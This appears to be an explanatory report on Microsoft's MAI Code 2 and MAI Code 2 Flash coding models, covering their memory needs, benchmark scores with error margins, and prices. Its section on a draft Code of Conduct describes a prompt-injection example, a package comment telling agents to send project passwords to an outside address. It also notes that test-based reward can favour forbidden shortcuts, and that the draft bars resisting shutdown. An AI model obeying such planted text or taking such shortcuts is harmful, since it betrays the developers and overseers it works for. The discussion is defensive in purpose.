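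Microsoft AI recommends more than 120 GB of memory, over twice the size of the model. Part of the difference is for the key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. The cache grows with the conversation, and 송 reports a peak of 75.5 GB with the full 256,000-token context. The software that runs the model also needs working space.

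The operating system, code editor, browser and the program under development also need memory. On computers with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, which Microsoft chose for the launch, the main processor and graphics processor share a single pool of memory. A 128 GB machine has about 52 GB left when the model's memory use peaks. 智东西's *首款RTX Spark电脑，开卖！可跑1200亿参数大模型* (2026) lists Microsoft's 128 GB laptop, the Surface Laptop Ultra, at $5,899.99.

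In *Local AI in GitHub Copilot*, the developer El Bruno (2026) describes trying the model on different hardware, a computer with hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary memory and four 16 GB graphics cards. The cards' combined 64 GB was enough for the model but not for the cache at full context, so the program stopped with an out-of-memory error. It ran once El Bruno reduced the context size.

Microsoft doesn't charge for tokens that the model processes locally, but the user may have to wait for them. On an RTX Spark machine, the model reads about 770 tokens a second with a 128,000-token context, so reading a conversation of that length from scratch takes nearly three minutes. Vijayan measured a writing speed of about 51 tokens a second with a 120,000-token input. To speed up writing, Microsoft uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model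 checks them together.

Users can choose the local model or let Copilot decide. *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (Nikoletich and Schaefer, 2026) announced that by the end of October Copilot would begin routing tasks automatically, running some on the device and sending others to a larger model in the cloud. The automatic setting takes the cache into account, because switching models during a long conversation can require processing the whole conversation again.

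## November 2026: what MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash do

The first generation of MAI coding models had only Flash versions, which were small, cheap and meant for everyday help. At Ignite, Microsoft split the work between two models, with MAI Code 2 Flash for everyday jobs and the larger MAI Code 2 for harder ones. GitHub calls this a move from "lightweight coding assistance to complex, agentic software engineering".

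### Which model for which job

Microsoft AI recommends MAI Code 2 for deep debugging, changes across many files, reasoning about all the code in a project, user interfaces and getting code ready for production. It recommends Flash for explaining code, targeted edits, routine fixes and quick successive drafts.

A sequel to the renewal-date example shows the kind of job that suits MAI Code 2. The fix has gone live, and in April customers who signed up on 31 January complain that they now pay on the 28th of every month. The date function gives the right answer for every date it receives, and all the tests pass. The fault is in the billing program, which saves 28 February as the customer's renewal date and counts the next month from there. The original 31 is lost. To repair this, a model has to:

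1. trace the wrong date from the invoice back to the billing program;
2. find all the other code that calculates or displays a renewal date, such as reminder emails, refunds and the customer's account page, even where the word "renewal" doesn't appear;
3. add a database field for the original sign-up day and make all of that code use it;
4. write a migration, a script that fills in the new field for existing customers;
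5. add a test that follows one customer through several months, because a test of a single month can't catch the bug.

A million-line codebase, at roughly ten tokens per line, is about 40 times the size of the first generation's context window. Reasoning about a whole repository therefore depends on searching it well and keeping track of how its parts connect.

Microsoft AI also says MAI Code 2 delivers changes that "code maintainers would merge", which is a higher standard than passing tests. A script that only moved the affected customers back to the 31st might pass every test, but a careful maintainer would reject it because the bug would return the following February.

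When tuning the model for interface work, Microsoft focused on dashboards and visualisations, according to *MAI Code 2*, a summary of the announcement by the software directory TrustList. Companies build many of these for internal use.

Flash is better suited to jobs where the developer already knows what kind of change to make and where. Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI Code 2 and Flash*, quotes a company that develops automated-driving software and has to follow MISRA, a car-industry standard for reliable code. One MISRA rule, for instance, requires "switch" statements, which choose between several cases, to include a default for values that match none of them. A checking tool flags a missing default, the model adds one, and the tool confirms that the warning has gone. A large codebase may need the same repair hundreds of times. Some judgement is still necessary, since the right response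 to an unexpected value depends on what the car is doing. The company fine-tuned Flash on its own past fixes, so its experience is with a customised model, not the one in Copilot.

A mobile network operator described on the same page similarly uses a custom version of Flash for standard analysis of its 5G network and MAI Code 2 for more complex workflows.

Developers often have to choose a model before they know how hard the job is. "Customers are paying on the wrong day" sounds like a routine fix, so a developer could reasonably give it to Flash. Flash might solve it, or it might patch the date function a second time and leave the billing program unchanged. Starting with Flash and switching to MAI Code 2 after a failure is sensible when a wrong fix is easy to spot, but a mistake in billing dates may not show for a month.

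### The limits Microsoft sets

According to TrustList, Microsoft says it has not yet tuned either model for harder problems such as fundamental science research and very long agent tasks. Aleinikov also reports the limit on long autonomous work for MAI Code 2. Good results on ordinary bugs are therefore a poor guide to how the models would do on these harder problems.

Long tasks are difficult partly because mistakes accumulate. An agent that made a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps and never corrected one would finish a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Real agents do better because they run tests and undo some of their errors, but longer tasks depend more on how well they find and fix mistakes.

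The context window also fills up. At 5,000 tokens a step, a 256,000-token window is full after 51 steps. The harness then has to shorten the conversation, usually by having a model summarise it, and the summary may leave out something important, such as the reason for not changing a particular file.

The limit partly conflicts with Microsoft's sales pitch. Microsoft AI says customers want a price that lets them "run agents 24-7 doing real engineering work". Agents can still work through a queue of separate, fairly short tasks all night, but the limit is a problem for a customer who expects one agent to spend the weekend rewriting a payment system.

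MAI Code 2 may also struggle with tasks well short of "very long". In Microsoft's own tests, it trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by the most on SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov treats as a measure of complex, repository-scale work. Microsoft recommends the model for such work, among other uses.

The limit on science will affect fewer Copilot users, because Microsoft's warning concerns research problems, where part of the work is deciding what to simulate and whether the result means anything. A physicist who wants a faster simulation or a clearer chart needs only ordinary programming.

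### The design, compared with the first generation

Microsoft disclosed much more about the design of its first coding models than it has about the new ones.

| | MAI-Code-1-Flash (June) | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash (August) | MAI Code 2 Flash (November) | MAI Code 2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fast everyday help | Fast everyday help, with more command-line and .NET work | High-volume routine work | Complex work across many files |
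| Inputs | Text | Text and images | Text, probably images | Text, probably images |
| Parameters | 137 billion, 5 billion active | 138 billion, 5 billion active | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Context window | 256,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch |
| Training | Compressed MAI-Thinking-1 checkpoint, then agent tasks and reinforcement learning | Much the same, plus images | Not disclosed in detail | Not disclosed in detail |
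| Where it runs | Copilot, at first only in Visual Studio Code | Copilot, a Foundry preview and some PCs | Copilot and a limited Foundry preview | Copilot |

Microsoft does not appear to have published a model card for either new model, though both earlier models had one. TrustList found no context window or licence in the launch announcement. GitHub mentions "vision support" but does not make clear whether both models have it. The August model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, was the first in the family to accept images, so its successor probably does too.

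The missing parameter counts make Microsoft's prices harder to interpret. With the first generation, outsiders could estimate the computation behind each token from the 5 billion active parameters. They can't do that for version 2, so a low price might mean that the model is efficient or that Microsoft is accepting a thin margin or a loss. They also can't tell whether Flash would fit on a laptop, as MAI-Code-1.1-Flash does after compression. The name "Flash" doesn't indicate the new model's size, since Microsoft could have kept the name for a model several times larger.

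MAI Code 2 has no direct predecessor among the coding models. A natural guess is that it comes from MAI-Thinking-1, as the first Flash model did, but with less compression or none. Microsoft hasn't confirmed this, and it is unclear whether the company kept to its June rule against distilling other companies' models.

Some of the groundwork for version 2 probably dates from August. According to Microsoft AI's data card, the training images for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash included interface screenshots and visual layouts, which would also help a model build dashboards. According to the model's product page, *mai code 1*, Microsoft custom-trained it for Visual Studio Code and Copilot's command-line tool. If Microsoft trained version 2 the same way, the new models also have an advantage in Copilot.

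### Who can use them, and where

MAI Code 2 is available on Copilot's Pro, Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. Flash is on all of those and on the Free and Student plans. GitHub offers both models in ten places:

- five code editors: Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio, JetBrains, Xcode and Eclipse;
- the command-line tool, the Copilot app, GitHub's website and its phone apps;
- the Copilot cloud agent, which works in the background on a remote machine and proposes its changes for review.

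The cloud agent is the most demanding of these settings because the developer may see nothing until the work is finished, so an early misunderstanding can affect everything after it. In an editor, the developer can watch each command and interrupt.

Administrators of Business and Enterprise plans control the models through a policy in Copilot's settings. New models turn on automatically unless an administrator has turned off that default for all models or disabled the specific model. A company that wants to review each model before its programmers use it has to turn off the default, because disabling MAI Code 2 alone won't keep the next model from turning on.

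Developers can apply to build Flash into their own products through Foundry, Microsoft's Azure service, where the model is in a limited-access preview, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash*. TrustList lists no such preview for MAI Code 2. Aleinikov mentions MAI Licensed Weights, an Ignite offering for enterprises, but it is unclear whether the offering covers either coding model.

Microsoft has promised to release both models on OpenRouter, Vercel, Hermes, OpenCode and Kilo, but hasn't given dates. OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models through one interface, and OpenCode and Kilo are coding agents with their own harnesses. These releases would let outsiders test the models with tools that Microsoft doesn't control, which would help separate the models' quality from the benefit of training them for Copilot.

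Microsoft also optimised MAI Code 2 Flash further for office work to make MAI Work Flash, a single model that serves Microsoft 365 products and Fabric IQ, part of the company's data-analysis platform. Microsoft had already made a model from MAI-Code-1-Flash in July, but that one was only for Excel. Sharing one model across products saves memory, but Microsoft has to make sure that training for one product doesn't make the model worse in another.

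### What Microsoft has disclosed about safety

Microsoft's model cards for the first generation name three security tests, CyberBench, CyberSecEval and SecRepo, but give no scores. CyberBench covers language tasks in cybersecurity. Meta's CyberSecEval checks, among other things, whether a model writes insecure code and whether it helps with cyberattacks. SecRepo is probably SecRepoBench, which has a model complete code in real projects and checks the result for security flaws. These are reasonable tests for a coding model, but without scores a customer can't tell whether the models did well.

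Microsoft does not appear to have published new safety results for version 2. Such results would be more useful now than in June, because the larger model takes on harder work and runs in more places. The ability to trace a fault through a large codebase also helps an attacker find one to exploit. Microsoft sells a related ability for defence in MAI Cyber 2 Flash, released the same day.

It is also unclear which of Microsoft's internal safety processes applied. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft monitors its most capable models for early signs of high-risk abilities and assesses them more deeply if it finds any. Less capable models fall under its general AI governance programme. Microsoft claims that MAI Code 2 comes close to Opus 5.5 at coding, which is a reason to think the stricter process applied, but a specialised model can be strong at programming and still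 rank below the company's most capable models overall.

### The draft Code of Conduct and a coding agent

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on rules for how its own models behave, which it announced in *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes several more practical rules that are directly relevant to coding agents.

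The billing repair shows how those rules would work. Under the draft, a model with access to a system should use the minimum privilege, so the agent should be able to edit the code and use a test database but should not hold the password to the real one. The model must also tell people about "durable operations" before running them. The migration is clearly one because it rewrites customers' records, so the agent should show the developer the script first. Edits to a file on a separate branch are much easier to undo, and a developer would soon tire of approving every one.

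Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping condition. Once it is met, the model may not continue or restart without new permission. Here the condition might be that the new test passes and the migration is ready for review. If the agent notices a similar bug in the code for gift vouchers, it should report the bug and stop. Developers who would prefer it to carry on could agree to a broader condition at the start.

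Another rule is that tool outputs, files, web pages and other AI systems have no authority by default. This is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, a comment in a downloaded software package might contain an instruction for AI agents to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The agent should treat that comment as text in a file and ignore the instruction.

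The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because coding agents should act on what they read. In the original example, the agent changed its fix after an error message showed that the test expected 29 February. Many projects also have a file with build and test instructions for contributors. The agent has to use such material as evidence about the developer's task without taking new tasks from it. Because the rule applies only "by default", a developer can still tell the agent to follow a particular file.

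When instructions conflict, the Code comes first, the operator's policies second and the user's preferences third. Operators are the organisations and individuals that build products with Microsoft's models through its API. If a company builds its own agent on Flash in Foundry and forbids changes to the database, that policy overrides a programmer's request for one. Under the Code, neither the company nor the programmer could have the model hide its actions from an auditor. The roles are less clear in Copilot, where GitHub builds the product but the customer's administrator sets some of the policies.

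The Code also takes priority over completing a task, so a model should fail the task if success would meaningfully violate the Code. This could conflict with the kind of reinforcement learning Microsoft described for MAI-Thinking-1, which rewards a model when the tests pass. In such an environment, an agent may earn nothing if it stops to ask for permission, but may earn the full reward if it takes a forbidden shortcut, unless the environment blocks or penalises the shortcut. The written rules won't change this behaviour until Microsoft builds them into training.

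In September, Microsoft said it was not using the draft to train its models, and that a revised version due towards the end of the year would guide development in 2027 and beyond. MAI Code 2 came out two months after the draft, so the draft probably had little or no effect on its training. Hennis notes that Microsoft calls the document a north star, not a guarantee of how the models perform today.

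The Code covers Microsoft's models wherever an operator uses them, but it doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. A programmer who switches from MAI Code 2 to Claude Opus 5.5 in Copilot's menu is therefore using a model outside the Code, even though the screen and the tools look the same. For an administrator, limits in the harness are more dependable, because limits such as withholding the database password and requiring approval before a migration apply whichever model the programmer picks.

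## The coding benchmarks Microsoft reported at launch

Microsoft claimed that MAI Code 2 nearly matches GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, based on average scores across four benchmarks. It had tested its earlier coding models on only one of the four, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The other three, FrontierCode v1.1, SWE-Atlas and DeepSWE 1.1, have tasks that are larger than the bug fixes in SWE-Bench Verified or of a different kind.

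### What an agent has to do in each test

DeepSWE 1.1 tests whether an agent can write a fairly large piece of software from a short request. Its developers wrote the tasks from scratch instead of adapting old changes from GitHub, so that no model would have seen the answers in pre-training. The tasks span 91 code repositories and five programming languages. The prompts are about half as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the solutions take 5.5 times as much code. Hand-written checks test how the finished software behaves, so an agent can pass with a different design from the one the benchmark's developers had in mind.

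Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, all on the command line. An agent might have to set up a server or get an old program to compile. Automated tests then check the machine's final state.

SWE-Atlas, from Scale AI, covers programming work other than fixing bugs. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, in *SWE Atlas*, describe 124 questions about codebases, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. With the faulty billing program, an agent might have to:

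- explain what happens to the renewal date of a customer who signs up on 31 January, which means following the date through several files and running the code;
- write a test that would catch the bug;
- move the date calculations for emails, refunds and the account page into one shared function, with every date staying the same.

*SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) argues that this kind of work determines whether people can trust a code change. It is also harder to grade, because a test suite can't mark a written explanation and someone has to decide what a good answer must include.

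FrontierCode v1.1 comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, an agent gets a short task description and the project's rules on testing and style, and has to work out what else the maintainers want. The descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The changes are smaller than DeepSWE's, but Cognition found that agents had more trouble with them.

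According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark has 150 tasks, and the main score covers the hardest 100. Each attempt earns points on weighted criteria, but gets zero if it fails any criterion marked as a "blocker". Cognition averages five attempts per task.

FrontierCode's main score gives partial credit, so a score of 52% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 52% of a model's changes. For example, a model scores 40% if half of its attempts avoid every blocker and earn 80% of the points, while the other half each fail a blocker and score zero. Cognition publishes a separate pass rate to measure acceptance, but Microsoft seems to have used the main score, because its 56.0% for Opus 5.5 is close to the 54.6% in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). If so, Microsoft's average combines pass rates with a partial-credit score.

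### The test conditions

Aleinikov reports that Microsoft ran the four benchmarks in Copilot's command-line tool at maximum reasoning effort, under the name MSBench. According to TrustList, the models worked without subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to work on parts of a job, often at the same time.

Leaving out subagents makes the comparison simpler, but it may lower the scores of models that are good at dividing up work. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists OpenAI's own Terminal-Bench 2.1 results for the older GPT-5.6 Sol as 88.8% without subagents and 91.9% with them, a difference of about three tasks.

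Testing at maximum effort is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but developers often choose a lower setting to save time and money. The models might rank differently at lower settings, since reasoning less hurts some models more than others. The highest setting also isn't always the best one. Epoch AI lists each model's FrontierCode score at the effort level that worked best for it.

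Limits on the number of steps can also affect scores. In July 2026 Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* raised the limit in its test harness from 250 steps to 500 to give newer models more room to explore. A model that investigates slowly and thoroughly would lose more from a tight limit than one that goes straight to an answer.

The shared harness may favour Microsoft's model, as it may have in June. On the SWE-Atlas codebase questions, Scale Labs lists GPT-5.4 at 40.8% in OpenAI's Codex and 36.3% in a basic research harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 30% in the basic harness. Each model did better in its own developer's harness, though either difference could be due to chance.

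### How Microsoft got 96% and 98%

Aleinikov lists these scores for MAI Code 2 and Opus 5.5:

| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | +4.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | +5.9 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | −14.4 |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% | −2.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 64.1%. Microsoft's percentages come from dividing the averages:

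63.2 / 65.3 = 96.8% of Opus 5.5

63.2 / 64.1 = 98.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol

Microsoft apparently rounded both figures down, which slightly undersells its model.

The averages are close because large differences on individual benchmarks cancel out. MAI Code 2 beat Opus 5.5 on two benchmarks and lost on two, and its loss on SWE-Atlas was bigger than its two wins combined. Without SWE-Atlas, MAI Code 2 would average 69.9%, or 103% of Opus 5.5's 67.9%.

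Giving SWE-Atlas more weight has the opposite effect. Microsoft weights the four benchmarks equally, although SWE-Atlas has about three times as many tasks as Terminal-Bench. DeepSWE must have at least 91 tasks if every repository supplies one. Assuming 91 tasks, weighting every task equally would give averages of about 56% for MAI Code 2 and 62% for Opus 5.5, putting MAI Code 2 at 90% of Opus 5.5's performance.

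Equal weights are a normal choice, and Microsoft deserves some credit for including a benchmark on which its model did badly. But a customer shouldn't expect 96% of Opus 5.5's quality on any particular job. MAI Code 2 may be more useful than Opus 5.5 to a team that mostly builds new features, but it would probably be much less useful to one that mostly works out what old code does.

### Opus 5.5's low score on Terminal-Bench

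Opus 5.5's 78.7% on Terminal-Bench is surprisingly low. R&D World lists an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, at 78.9% in OpenAI's figures and 82.7% in Anthropic's. Opus 5.5 may be no better than Opus 4.8 at command-line work, but more likely something in Microsoft's set-up lowered its score. Possible causes include the harness and the use of maximum reasoning effort, which can make a model run out of time on tasks it would otherwise finish.

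If Opus 5.5 had also scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, MAI Code 2's lead there would shrink from about five tasks to fewer than two, and Opus 5.5's overall average would rise to 66.3%.

MAI Code 2's score is good but not exceptional. GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI's cheaper line of models, scored almost the same, 84.3%, in OpenAI's figures. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists six models between 88.3% and 92.8%, although those scores come from other harnesses. Opus 5.5 is relatively easy to beat on this test.

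MAI Code 2 compares better on DeepSWE. Its 73.2% would put it near the top of Cognition's table, just behind GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% and about level with Cognition's own SWE-2 at 73.0%. But the same six models all scored between 67.4% and 74.1%, so DeepSWE barely distinguishes them.

### What could explain the gap on SWE-Atlas

Aleinikov calls the 14.4-point gap a "cliff" and concludes that MAI Code 2 can't simply replace Opus 5.5 on complex work across a repository. That may be right, but complexity alone is a poor explanation of the gap, because MAI Code 2 did well on DeepSWE, which also requires large solutions.

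The kind of work may matter more. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench both use automatic checks to decide whether what an agent produces works. In much of MAI-Thinking-1's reinforcement learning, Microsoft likewise rewarded the model for passing hidden tests. If it trained MAI Code 2 similarly, the model has had a lot of practice at passing tests and perhaps less at explaining a program or reorganising it neatly. MAI Code 2 also trailed on FrontierCode, where a working change can still lose points for poor design. Four benchmarks are too few to establish such a pattern, and Microsoft hasn't described the training in enough detail to check this explanation.

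The result gives some reason to doubt GitHub's advice to use MAI Code 2 for refactoring. Refactoring is one of the three kinds of work in SWE-Atlas, and Opus 5.5 scored a third higher on the benchmark as a whole.

### Is a gap of one or two points meaningful?

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that its developers could have written, and another sample of the same kind would give somewhat different scores. For a model that passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

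standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For MAI Code 2 on Terminal-Bench, *p* is 0.846 and *n* is 89, so the standard error is 3.8 points. For Opus 5.5 it is 4.3 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 5.8 points. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about 11 points, so a lead of 5.9 points could easily be luck.

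The same calculation for all four benchmarks gives:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between the models | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | at least 91 | 4.2 points | up to 13 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 5.9 points | 11 points |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 | 14.4 points | 8 points |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 100 | 4.0 points | 14 points |
| Average of the four | | 2.1 points | 6 points |

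Only the SWE-Atlas gap is larger than its margin of error. It would still be larger if Microsoft used just the 124 codebase questions, which would raise the margin to about 12 points. On DeepSWE, it would take roughly 900 tasks to distinguish a 4.2-point lead from chance.

These margins are probably too wide. Both models were tested on the same tasks, but the calculation treats them as if they had been tested on separate sets. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so a selection with unusually many hard tasks lowers both scores and changes the difference less. FrontierCode's partial credit also reduces the variation. If these effects cut the margin on the average by a third, it would still be about 4 points, twice the gap between MAI Code 2 and Opus 5.5.

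Running each task several times averages out random variation in the model's results on that task, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using only 89 tasks.

Scale Labs seems similarly cautious about small gaps. Five results from 31.2% to 40.8% share second place on the leaderboard for its codebase questions.

The 2.1-point gap to Opus 5.5 and the 0.9-point gap to GPT-6.1 Sol are therefore too small to show which model is better. With a margin of 6 points, Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from about 4 points behind MAI Code 2 to about 8 points ahead. "Nearly matches" is a fair description of the averages, but they aren't precise enough to support a figure like 96% or 98%.

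The formula also leaves out every source of error except the choice of tasks. If Copilot's harness lowers Opus 5.5's score by four points, adding more tasks will make the score more precise but won't remove that four-point error.

### Harder versions of two benchmarks

Newer versions of two of the benchmarks existed before Microsoft's launch. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October, three weeks before Ignite. Compared with version 1.1, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading criteria are stricter. Cognition's scores show how much this separates models that had looked alike:

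| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

On version 1.1, all six models were within 8 points of each other. On version 2.0, the range is almost 22 points. MAI Code 2's 52.0% would fall between GPT-6 Astra and SWE-2, which were 3.3 points apart on the old version and are 18.9 apart on the new one. Its score on version 1.1 therefore gives little idea of whether it would hold up like Astra or drop like SWE-2. (Cognition makes SWE-2, so it had no motive to write a benchmark that shows the model in a bad light.)

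Terminal-Bench is similar. In September, Cognition reported 92.8% for SWE-2 and 91.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on version 2.1. On Terminal-Bench 4, the same two models scored 27.3% and 55.8%, respectively. Several models now pass about 90% of version 2.1, so few of its tasks still distinguish them.

Microsoft had a decent excuse for staying with FrontierCode 1.1, because three weeks is a short time to switch to a new benchmark before a launch. It had less of an excuse for using Terminal-Bench 2.1, since Cognition was already publishing results for version 4 ten weeks before Ignite, but version 2.1 does allow a comparison with the August model.

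These results matter for the claim of near-parity because two models can score almost the same on tasks that both can handle and then differ enormously on harder ones. Microsoft presents MAI Code 2 as a model for everyday work, and the older benchmark versions may be the better guide to how it performs there. They are much weaker evidence that it could replace Opus 5.5 on the hardest jobs.

### MAI Code 2 Flash, averaged over three benchmarks

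Microsoft compared MAI Code 2 Flash with two of its competitors' small models and left FrontierCode out of the comparison. *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026) gives average scores on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas of 61.0% for Flash, 55.1% for GPT-6 Luna and 53.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Flash's leads of 5.9 and 7.1 points are larger than any overall gap in the comparison with Opus 5.5. The margin of error, calculated in the same cautious way, is about 7 points, but it is probably nearer 5 because the models worked on the same tasks. Flash's wins are therefore likely to be real in Copilot's harness, though they could be partly due to the harness suiting Flash better than its rivals.

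On its product page, Microsoft AI says Flash performs 12% better than Haiku 5.5. The lead calculated from the averages is 13%, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. TrustList's summary of the launch announcement more modestly describes Flash as "comparable" to the two rivals.

On the same three benchmarks, MAI Code 2 averages 67.0% and Flash averages 61.0%. MAI Code 2's overall average of 63.2% includes a difficult benchmark that Flash's average leaves out, so comparing the overall averages understates the gap between the two models.

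Because Microsoft left out FrontierCode, Flash also has no score on the one benchmark that tests whether maintainers would accept a change. The closest evidence is a customer's testimonial on Microsoft's product page. The automated-driving company that fine-tuned Flash on its own MISRA fixes reports that, in cases where its usual frontier models' fixes had needed human rework, Flash produced fixes that were ready to merge 44% of the time.

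That is useful to the company, but it doesn't show that Flash is better than those models, because the company chose cases where the other models had fallen short. Suppose the frontier models fail on 100 out of 1,000 warnings and Flash fixes 44 of those. Flash might still fail on 200 of the 900 that the frontier models fixed. The company could sensibly try Flash after another model fails, but it would need results on all 1,000 warnings to choose a single model for everything.

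### The blind test of front-end designs

Microsoft also compared MAI Code 2 with GPT-6.1 Sol on designing front ends, the parts of programs that people see and click on. TrustList reports that 258 annotators compared the designs without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred MAI Code 2's work 64% of the time.

A majority of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. If each annotator had cast one vote, 64% would be about 165 votes to 93, with a 95% range of 58% to 70%. Each annotator may well have judged several pairs, which would give more votes in total. But one person's votes tend to reflect the same taste, so they would add less information than the same number of votes from different people.

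It is less clear who the annotators were. The product page puts the result under the heading "Preferred by developers" but calls the voters "users". Companies usually pay annotators to label or compare data, and annotators may not know how to program. Ordinary users are good judges of whether a screen looks clear and attractive, but developers could better judge whether they could maintain the code behind it, provided they saw the code.

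It matters just as much whether the annotators saw a screenshot or a working page. A screenshot would let them judge layout, colour and readability, and a working page would also let them try the buttons and resize the window. Even then, they might not have noticed a mistake in the numbers. In the subscription company's case, someone comparing two models' dashboards of next month's renewals could easily vote for a handsome one with half the dates wrong over a plain one with the right dates.

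A vote also doesn't measure how much better the preferred design was. The result would be the same whether 64% of the annotators slightly preferred one of two good pages or found the other page unusable. Votes don't measure how well a page works for blind people who rely on screen readers, or how long the model took to build it.

The choice of designs could also have helped Microsoft's model, which was tuned for dashboards and visualisations. If these made up most of the test, the 64% would be weak evidence of how well the model designs an online shop or a game. The result is still a good reason to try the model for internal dashboards, which many companies want to look presentable without hiring a designer.

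### Terminal-Bench scores from the first generation to the second

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the only one of the four benchmarks for which Microsoft has also published scores for the earlier coding models:

| Model | Score | Tasks out of 89 | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 51.7% | about 46 | based on Visual Studio Code |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 62.9% | about 56 | based on Visual Studio Code |
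| MAI Code 2 | 84.6% | about 75 | Copilot's command-line tool |

The 54.8% that Microsoft reported for MAI-Code-1-Flash in June doesn't belong in this series, because it comes from Terminal-Bench 2.

MAI Code 2 is almost certainly better at command-line work than the August model. The score rose almost 22 points between August and November, which is too large a gain to be luck when the margin of error is about 12 points. The rise is also larger than the usual effect of a new harness. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 differ by 3.8 points.

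It is hard to say how much better MAI Code 2 is, because several things changed at once. Microsoft ran it in a command-line tool, which suits a command-line test. But the August announcement and model card give conflicting descriptions of the earlier harness, so the harness may have changed less than the table suggests.

Reasoning effort is probably the bigger problem. MAI Code 2 ran at the maximum, but Microsoft didn't list the level for the earlier models. With more reasoning, a model can plan its commands, check the results and retry after mistakes, which helps on long tasks. If MAI-Code-1.1-Flash ran at a moderate level in August, it might have scored well above 62.9% at the maximum. Rerunning all three models in the same version of the harness, at the same few effort levels, would separate the improvement in the models from the change in settings.

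Even that test would compare two small models with one that Microsoft built for harder work. MAI Code 2 Flash is the natural successor to MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and its average gives a rough lower limit for its Terminal-Bench score. It averaged 61.0% over three benchmarks, for a total of 183 points. If it did no better than MAI Code 2 on DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas, it scored at most 116.3 points on those two combined, and so at least 66.7 on Terminal-Bench. On that assumption, it solved at least three more Terminal-Bench tasks than the August model, and possibly many more.

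## What the models cost, during and after the launch discount

Microsoft's benchmark scores put MAI Code 2 about level with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so the main reason to switch to it is price. At launch it is far cheaper than either. Its prices double after 17 May 2027. If its rivals' prices stay the same, an attempt will then cost about 80% as much as with GPT-6.1 Sol and about 10% as much as with Opus 5.5.

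### Prices per token

GitHub converts Copilot users' token charges into credits worth one cent each. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists separate rates for input, cached input (text the model has already read) and output. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
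| MAI Code 2, until 17 May 2027 | 0.50 | not reported | 2.50 |
| MAI Code 2, list price | 1.00 | not reported | 5.00 |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 input tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer requests | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.50 |
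| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.00 |

The MAI Code 2 prices come from Aleinikov. The MAI-Code-1-Flash price comes from the AI Model Intelligence catalogue and is consistent with the 73% cut GitHub announced for the model's successor. TrustList found no token price for MAI Code 2 Flash in Microsoft's announcement, so cost per task is the only way to compare it with its rivals.

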